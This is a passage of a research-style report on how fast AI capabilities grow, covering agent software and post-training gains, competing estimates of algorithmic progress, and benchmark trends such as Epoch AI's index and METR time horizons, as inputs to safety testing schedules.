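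METR then tried to raise the success rate by adding tools, rewriting the prompts, and training a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The rate rose to 38 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once it has already been competently fine-tuned to act as an agent.

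METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the measured jump from 5 to 30 percent may be too large. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, so the later gain may be too small. METR correctly expected that substantial room for improvement remained. Six months after it published these results, OpenAI released o1, using a kind of training that METR hadn't tried. Even a team that tests known methods thoroughly can't learn from them how much the next method will add.

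*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison across a wider range of abilities. A team at Amazon took the public base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and put it through eight stages of post-training. The first was fine-tuning on nine million examples, and the others used reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following, tool use, web search and general helpfulness. Z.ai's own release and another model, INTELLECT-3, use the same base, so differences between the three come from post-training alone.

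| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| Customer service for a telecom company (Tau2-Bench) | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 60.3 | 45.4 | 53.0 |

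Amazon's version scored 60 points higher than Z.ai's in telecom customer service, 0.2 higher in competition mathematics, and 7 lower in creative writing. The average gain was 16 points across all twenty tests that Chang and colleagues ran, 6 across the six tests of reasoning and knowledge, and 22 across the five tests of instructions and alignment. Each average is correct, but a developer could report the improvement as modest or large by choosing which tests to include.

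The comparison probably favours Amazon's model. Chang and colleagues ran all three models with their own test software, and mostly tested agent skills in the same software they had used to train those skills. Z.ai's model might do better in a setting closer to its own training. But that doesn't explain the near-tie in mathematics or the loss in creative writing.

### How much does agent software add?

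Estimates of the effect of agent software differ sharply across recent experiments, which makes it hard for a developer to account for that effect with a fixed allowance.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with three versions of agent software on 100 software repair tasks. The simplest version had no way to retry after an error. The fullest checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised one model's score by 13 points and the other two by 8.5. Changing the model but not the software moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points. In this experiment, the variance due to software was nearly eight times the variance due to models.

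*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports almost the reverse. It tested three other models with three agent programs on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7 percent, and the agent program 0.3 percent. The agent program mainly affected token use. One model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one program and 2.6 million with another.

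Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were nearly tied on a public leaderboard, which keeps the effect of the model small, and deliberately made their simplest software minimal. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared only competent programs. Replacing poor software with decent software therefore seems to help a great deal on coding tasks, while switching between decent programs seems to help very little.

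METR (2026) found the same with two leading models. Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. METR measured each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, with its developer's agent and with METR's own, more general software. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7 percent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5 percent. Allowing Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

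The choice of agent software can matter much more outside ordinary software work. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests whether agents can analyse data from spatial biology, which maps where molecules sit in tissue. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models METR tested, scored 38.4 percent with a basic agent, 48.1 percent with Claude Code and 61.7 percent with an agent from Latch. Claude Code added about ten points here, though it made no difference on METR's tasks. Some of the abilities that safety policies cover, such as making biological weapons, also require specialist work, so a tester who relies on general agent software could badly underestimate a model in such a field.

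Even the ranking of models can change with the software. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different agent programs agree on which models are best. Its reliability score is 0.852 on one benchmark, which means close agreement, and only 0.151 on a test of web browsing. The second score is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577, but it is low enough to rule out using the same allowance for software on all tests.

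Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared cost as well as accuracy, using public results for 18 models on several agent benchmarks. In the best cases, switching from general agent software to a specialised program gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the same switch helped some models and hurt others. These comparisons depend heavily on the general agent used as the baseline, and some of the specialised programs may work well only on their own benchmark. Still, a hundredfold saving could let someone afford an attack they otherwise couldn't, even if the model's best score never changed.

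To stop using calendar time as a proxy, a developer would need to know how fast the best available techniques improve a given model. Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring that rate in 2023 and noted that it would help companies decide how large a safety buffer to keep. Gundlach and colleagues found too little data over time to say how quickly agent software has improved or how much further it could improve. Two researchers who sign themselves Eli and Joel made an early attempt to forecast future gains, using the compute-equivalent gain as their unit, and acknowledged that it involved a lot of guesswork.

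## How fast do training algorithms improve, and why do estimates disagree?

For pre-training, researchers do have a common scale for algorithmic progress. They measure how much better methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance each year. If developers need a third as much compute as last year for the same result, algorithms have improved by a factor of 3.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast training algorithms usually improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. The earlier figure of almost seven months for a fourfold rise in effective compute uses Anthropic's assumption that algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year. At a factor of 60, the same rise would take only three months.

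### Fitting a rate to past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, and could use only the 231 models whose size, amount of training data, date and loss on a standard collection of text were known. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

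They started from a scaling law that other researchers had found by experiment:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can eliminate. A larger model shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third. Ho and colleagues assume that each parameter and token counts for more every year, growing at a fixed rate, so that a model from 2020 behaves like a larger model from 2015. The growth rate that best fits the results is their estimate of algorithmic progress.

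On this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure that other researchers also quote for 2012 to 2023. The total is very uncertain because small differences in the rate compound. Over ten years, a halving every 14.3 months gives a gain of about 340-fold, while a halving every 4.5 months gives about 100 million-fold. Ho and colleagues also point out that their data contain no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold gain.

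Their method can't measure progress over short periods or the effect of a single invention. An average halving time of eight months therefore doesn't show that any particular eight months brought a halving. The estimate also leaves out post-training enhancements, which Anthropic's calendar rule was meant to cover.

Estimates also depend on the level of performance tracked. As a check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched three well-known ones with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. Estimates for image recognition vary more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the halving time is 7.7 months for models that label 60 percent of images correctly and 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for models that label 88 percent correctly. Few models had reached 88 percent, so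 the shorter halving time probably reflects sparse data more than faster progress.

### Do better labs use more data, or less?

Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better algorithms than others, and that developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

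If the developers with the best algorithms also gather the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes all of the improvement to data and so understates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms instead let developers lead the market with less data, the fit overstates it. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 percent a year. The estimate was 16.5 percent when data and algorithmic quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on assumptions about how much developers differ, but the simulation shows that the error can be large in either direction.

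One comparison suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. The exponent β, which describes how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. They divide by β to calculate the rate of progress in using data, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes that rate about nine times smaller. Each token would then become worth only about 10 percent more every year, rather than about 2.5 times as much.

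Whitfill calls the factor of nine very much a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had also noticed the gap and attributed it mainly to the sizes of their models, most of which fall in a range where the two exponents are hard to tell apart. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the 2024 paper's authors concedes that the objection is potentially devastating.

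Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, later estimated separate effects for training compute, release period and developer. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that progress shared by all developers multiplied the value of compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or by roughly 3.5 a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate, but it doesn't fully answer Whitfill, because a developer may still give more compute to whichever of its models has the best recipe.

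Efficiency varied much more between models than it improved across the field. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release period, efficiency at the 90th percentile was 41 times that at the 10th, a larger difference than the whole field's progress over a year and a half. Some of this gap reflects models that specialise in certain subjects, and on a test of hard mathematics the gap was 186-fold. A model's release date is therefore weak evidence of its efficiency.

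In both studies, added compute contributed more to the best models than better algorithms did. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to scale. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between the top models in their data.

### Taking a modern model apart

Experiments avoid the problem of developers' choices, because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small language model with 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

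| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the training steps | Under 1.05 |
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's work instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for updating the parameters | 1.67 |

Together with the move to the modern type of network, such changes gave the combined gain of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Reverting four post-2017 changes together removed a gain of only 1.33, although their separate gains multiply to 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the original Model T. Reverting one change at a time can therefore exaggerate its contribution.

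They then added published estimates for improvements they couldn't easily test: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. That brought the total to about 76, still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Most of it appeared when they trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold gain from switching to an early Transformer.

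The other improvement that grows with scale is a better division of compute between model size and data. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla research showed in 2022 that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 compute budgets.

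All the remaining changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, which brings the reconstructed total gain to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year from 2012 to 2023. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total are measured in logarithms, so that two successive tenfold gains count equally. By that measure, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the total. At a training budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions might yield a gain of only a factor of 20.

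The experiments give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range they tested. The evidence for the 3,360 figure is much weaker, because calculating it requires extending the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two curves' exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Under a looser way of varying the exponents, it ranges from 17 to more than two million. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The 22,000 figure is also an extrapolation, so the two figures being within a factor of 6.5 of each other isn't strong support for either.

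### Progress without a new idea

A gain that depends on scale can look like steady invention. Suppose that an older method's loss, above the unavoidable part, falls with compute C as a·C^(−α), and a newer method's as b·C^(−β), where β is larger than α. If the newer method matches the older one with G times less compute, then

a·C^(−α) = b·(C/G)^(−β),

and solving for G gives

G = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

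If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise the gain grows as developers use more compute, although neither method has changed.

The compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. With an illustrative value of 0.35 for 1 − α/β, developers who adopted the newer method and made no further algorithmic improvements would still appear to improve their algorithms by 64 percent a year, because 4.1 to the power 0.35 is about 1.64. Gundlach and colleagues report about 63 percent for a series of modern Transformers measured against LSTMs. Their fitted exponents, 0.067 and 0.093, give a power of 0.28 and a rate of 48 percent. If C instead stands for the newer model's compute, the power becomes 0.39 and the rate 73 percent. All of these values are subject to the uncertainty in the underlying curves.

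The same series of models shows no progress when measured against the newer method. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, each model combines a Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, which always saves a factor of 2 compared with an ordinary Transformer, so the yearly rate of improvement is zero. In practice, this saving may not be constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which it also grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰, so the size of the effect is still unclear.

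The choice of baseline matters for a safety policy that counts effective compute. If the baseline is the last fully tested model, it already uses a Transformer and a sensible amount of data, so a rate measured against LSTMs would overstate how quickly better algorithms bring the next test closer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme model to show what could happen if compute stopped growing. Researchers usually treat capability as A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. In that formula, better algorithms always help. The alternative is

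capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms now help only while A is below T. If developers stop adding compute, capability can't rise above T², however many good ideas they have. Someone who fitted the usual formula during years of growing compute would wrongly expect progress to continue.

Real progress probably lies between these extremes. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold total gain between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did (a doubling time of about 7 months) with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP (about 13 months). Even at constant compute, nearly all of the gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so the rate since then would be much slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* informally estimates that all other improvements to the learning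 algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year.

### Compute and time rose together

Data on past models can hardly separate these explanations. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 every year, efficiency that grows by 64 percent a year also grows as C^0.35, where C is compute. The two formulas therefore give the same prediction for every model on the trend. Their predictions differ only for models well off the trend, such as a small model trained with today's methods or a huge LSTM in 2012, which nobody trained.

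Small models have improved a great deal. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute that a major developer used to reach 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. This minimum fell 50-fold from its January 2023 level. Larger scale can't explain the improvement, since the later models used less compute.

Distillation might make training algorithms seem to improve faster than they do. A small model learns from a larger model's output, and published estimates of its training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Such savings matter for safety because they put an existing ability within reach of more people, but they don't show that developers could have built the larger model with less compute.

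Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from algorithms by comparing models within a family. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes that share a training recipe. Differences within a generation should therefore show the effect of compute alone. They placed models on a common scale of capability, the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

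capability = k · ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that factor is about 6.

Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the estimate greatly. The first Llama generation gives an estimate of a factor of 5 a year (interval 2 to 10), Llama 2 gives 4 (1 to 10), and Llama 3.1 gives 20 (7 to 50). Across all three, the plausible range runs from no progress to a factor of 50 a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why the Llama 3.1 estimate differs so much, and they trusted that estimate less.

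When Ho, Denain and colleagues defined the frontier as the models with the most efficient algorithms, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Both estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same factor at every scale. The team had too little data to test that assumption, so their results can't rule out Gundlach and colleagues' explanation.

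### Better algorithms or better data?

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they couldn't tell whether gains came from better text or from algorithms that learn more from the same text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the progress. As Epoch AI summarises the case, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text, and spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new designs at DeepSeek and Google and the success of reinforcement learning, though that success also depended partly on data.

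Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest text came from UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages.

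At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes reduced it by a factor of 15 over six years, or about 1.57 a year. That is about a third of the 44 expected from multiplying the separate reductions, so the gains again overlapped.

Patel and Han's result is good evidence that data mattered more for small models on these benchmarks but, as they explain, it's much weaker evidence about the largest models. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model may do better with a bigger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Many improvements to the recipe also let developers train very large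 models without instability or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, scored worse than those trained on the Reddit-linked pages, probably because the tests consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Coding tests might reverse that ranking. Patel and Han also tuned few settings for each recipe, so they consider the figure of 3.7 more uncertain than its error bars suggest.

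The recent public project nanochat trains a model for about $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers one possible breakdown of this 600-fold saving: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips, and 8 from better data. This breakdown is a guess, and other combinations would fit the total just as well.

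Gundlach and colleagues' findings are compatible with Patel and Han's because each team tested what the other held constant. Gundlach and colleagues kept the text fixed, so they couldn't have found a large effect of data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the gain from switching to that design, the largest in the other study. Neither team worked anywhere near the scale of a leading model. Epoch AI thinks that better data and scale both matter. It notes that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

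The mix of sources behind algorithmic gains affects how far past progress can guide a testing schedule. If most gains come from using known methods at larger scale, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth. If most come from data, progress could continue on the same chips, at least until developers run short of good text or ways to produce it.

### How much the disagreement changes a testing schedule

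The table gives the main estimates as yearly factors. The last column combines each estimate with the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute that Anthropic assumed in 2024, and shows how long effective compute takes to rise fourfold.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Months to a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 1.5–1.65 | 8.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 | 7.6 |
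| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 6.9 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | Not given | 6.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI, overall best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 4.5 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Patel and Han's range covers only the measurement error in their own experiment, and the range for Gundlach and colleagues covers only the 25 percent change in exponents. Epoch AI's range is its author's personal judgement of where the true value lies with 80 percent probability. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day. Epoch AI's estimate is also the only one meant to include post-training in full.

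The central estimates of the yearly factor differ more than sixfold, but the time to a fourfold rise only doubles, from about four and a half months to nine, because much of the rise comes from growth in training compute, which developers can count. At Epoch AI's upper limit of 50, the time falls to about three months, half of Anthropic's later testing interval. The calculation also assumes that gains from compute and algorithms multiply. If the newest methods help mainly at larger scale, part of the measured progress in algorithms reflects the growth of compute, and progress relative to the last tested model would be slower than in the table.

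The uncertainty affects broader forecasts even more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers. Of the model's inputs, published estimates disagree most about the rate of efficiency progress, by a factor of about ten. Learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

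Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random, so that developers' choices can't distort the result. A large developer could run a version of this by training models with its previous and current recipes, using several amounts of compute, and checking whether the gap between the recipes grows. Academic teams can do this only with small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017.

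## How steady is progress per month, and can a trend foresee a jump?

A testing schedule depends on how fast models improve from compute, algorithms and post-training combined. Benchmark scores measure this more directly than estimates of algorithmic progress. Judging by these scores, progress since late 2024 appears fairly steady from one half-year to the next. Over two or three months it has been much less even, and trend lines have predicted the large jumps poorly.

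### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark soon stops being useful, because models reach nearly full marks within a few years or even months. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by linking many benchmarks of different difficulty. In the 2025 paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function that CAISI also uses. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. With a slope of 2, a single unit is enough for 88 percent.

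Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average model had scores on only about seven benchmarks, but the method can compare two models with no benchmark in common as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The fit determines only differences in capability, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the scores onto a straight line over time.

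### Steady over half a year, uneven over a quarter

In data Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026, thirteen reasoning models set a new record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All of them are within 2.2 points of a fitted line that rises 14 points a year, so the largest miss equals less than two months of progress. The fit is close partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models. But progress isn't always so regular. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the record was only 0.3 points higher.

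The table uses the same data to show how much the best score rose in each quarter, starting on the 12th of the month.

| Quarter | Best score at start | Best score at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2024 | 136.6 | 136.6 | 0 |
| December 2024–March 2025 | 136.6 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| March–June 2025 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| June–September 2025 | 147.5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| September–December 2025 | 150.0 | 155.1 | 5.1 |
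| December 2025–March 2026 | 155.1 | 158.6 | 3.5 |
| March–June 2026 | 158.6 | 162.5 | 3.9 |
| June–1 September 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 0 |

The first three half-years brought gains of 6.0, 7.3 and 8.6 points, while the quarterly gains range from 0 to 6. Some of the unevenness depends on where the quarters begin and end, since OpenAI released o1 five days after the first quarter ended. The scores are also uncertain. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is about as wide as the biggest quarterly gain, six points. A developer who tested every three months could have expected about 3.5 points of progress between tests, but would have needed to allow for at least six.

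By late August 2026, the record had not moved for eleven weeks, and the trend line had risen 2.5 points above it. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November lists the same model at 169, perhaps because new results had come in. It lists Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, at 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 later that month.

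Epoch AI's trend line, extended to 9 November, gives 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points above the line, at the upper edge of the interval. The trend would have reached that level about five months later. Someone checking the index could have concluded in August that progress had stalled and in November that it had sped up.

### Measuring ability in working hours

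METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed.

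The set has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the index's formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete tasks of a little over an hour 80 percent of the time.

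A model with a two-hour horizon can reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. The new estimates were mostly within the old confidence intervals, but they tended to be lower for older models and higher for recent ones, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR now estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the update, gives a doubling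 time of about 3.5 months for recent models.

Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 7 if it doubles every 4.3 months, and almost 11 if it doubles every 3.5 months.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

The time horizon has become less reliable as models have improved, because few of METR's tasks are hard enough to challenge them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. No task in the current set is longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

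A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 73 days earlier. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached only about 431 minutes. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, its estimate for Opus 4.6 also fell to 431 minutes. The exact match is a coincidence, but most of the apparent acceleration came from a handful of public tasks, mainly in AI research. METR thinks the scores on those tasks are probably legitimate, because Anthropic said it had not trained on them and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at this type of task.

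The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. Under the formula, such failures are almost impossible for a strong model, so fitting them requires a flatter curve, which crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this overstates the model's real performance. Other reasonable curves also tend to give shorter 50 percent horizons for recent models.

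The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, which may inflate the horizons of the best models. Even without this error, METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. At the current doubling time, a factor of two is a little over four months of progress, so a single time horizon can't show whether a model is on schedule or four months early.

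Epoch AI's index is hard to fit when hardly any model does well on a new benchmark, because the scores provide little information about the benchmark's true difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### Claude Mythos Preview: six months of progress in two?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills that it did not release to the public. The system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, included Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. This version also uses internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The scores of earlier models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview's score was well above it.

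Anthropic measured the change by fitting two straight lines that met at a chosen model. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the break to the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, more than doubled the estimate of the new pace, to 67.4 points a year. That was 4.28 times the pace before the break, 15.7 points a year.

On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161. Anthropic released the first on 5 February, so the gap is about 8 points in two months. At the old rate, this would have taken

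8 ÷ 15.7 ≈ 0.51 years,

or about six months. The fitted slope gives a longer period, because two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals about 8.6 months of normal progress. At 67.4 points a year, the index would rise about 11 points in two months instead of 8. The fitted line may start below Opus 4.6's actual score, or the scores read from the chart may be slightly wrong. Six months is the better estimate of the jump, because it compares the two models directly.

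Two models are too few to establish a new rate of progress. The slope between these two is 8 points in a sixth of a year, or 48 points a year. Each point of error in the gap changes that slope by 6 points a year. If each of Anthropic's scores were as uncertain as Opus 4.6's score on the public index, about 1.6 points either way, the slope could range from about 34 to 62 points a year. This range covers only measurement error. A single jump followed by a return to the old pace would fit the data as well as a lasting acceleration would, and only scores from later models could distinguish the two.

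Epoch AI's public scores show how misleading such short comparisons can be. The index rose by 25 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then by 5 points a year from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, released in April. The rate over the whole period was 15 points a year, close to the old pace on Anthropic's index.

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7's score on the company's own index matched the earlier trend. This counts against the idea that all of Anthropic's models had begun to improve four times as fast. The jump could still be real, because Opus 4.7 probably belongs to a smaller class of models, and the advances behind Mythos Preview may have come too late to help it.

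Anthropic interviewed the people involved and said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It called this its most direct evidence on the cause, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially or scientifically sensitive. External reviewers received more information. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

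A larger training run may also have contributed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly in line with the long-term growth in training compute for the industry's largest models, but it could still have been a large step for Anthropic. If so, the jump came partly from an unusually large increase in compute, which a developer can't repeat every two months.

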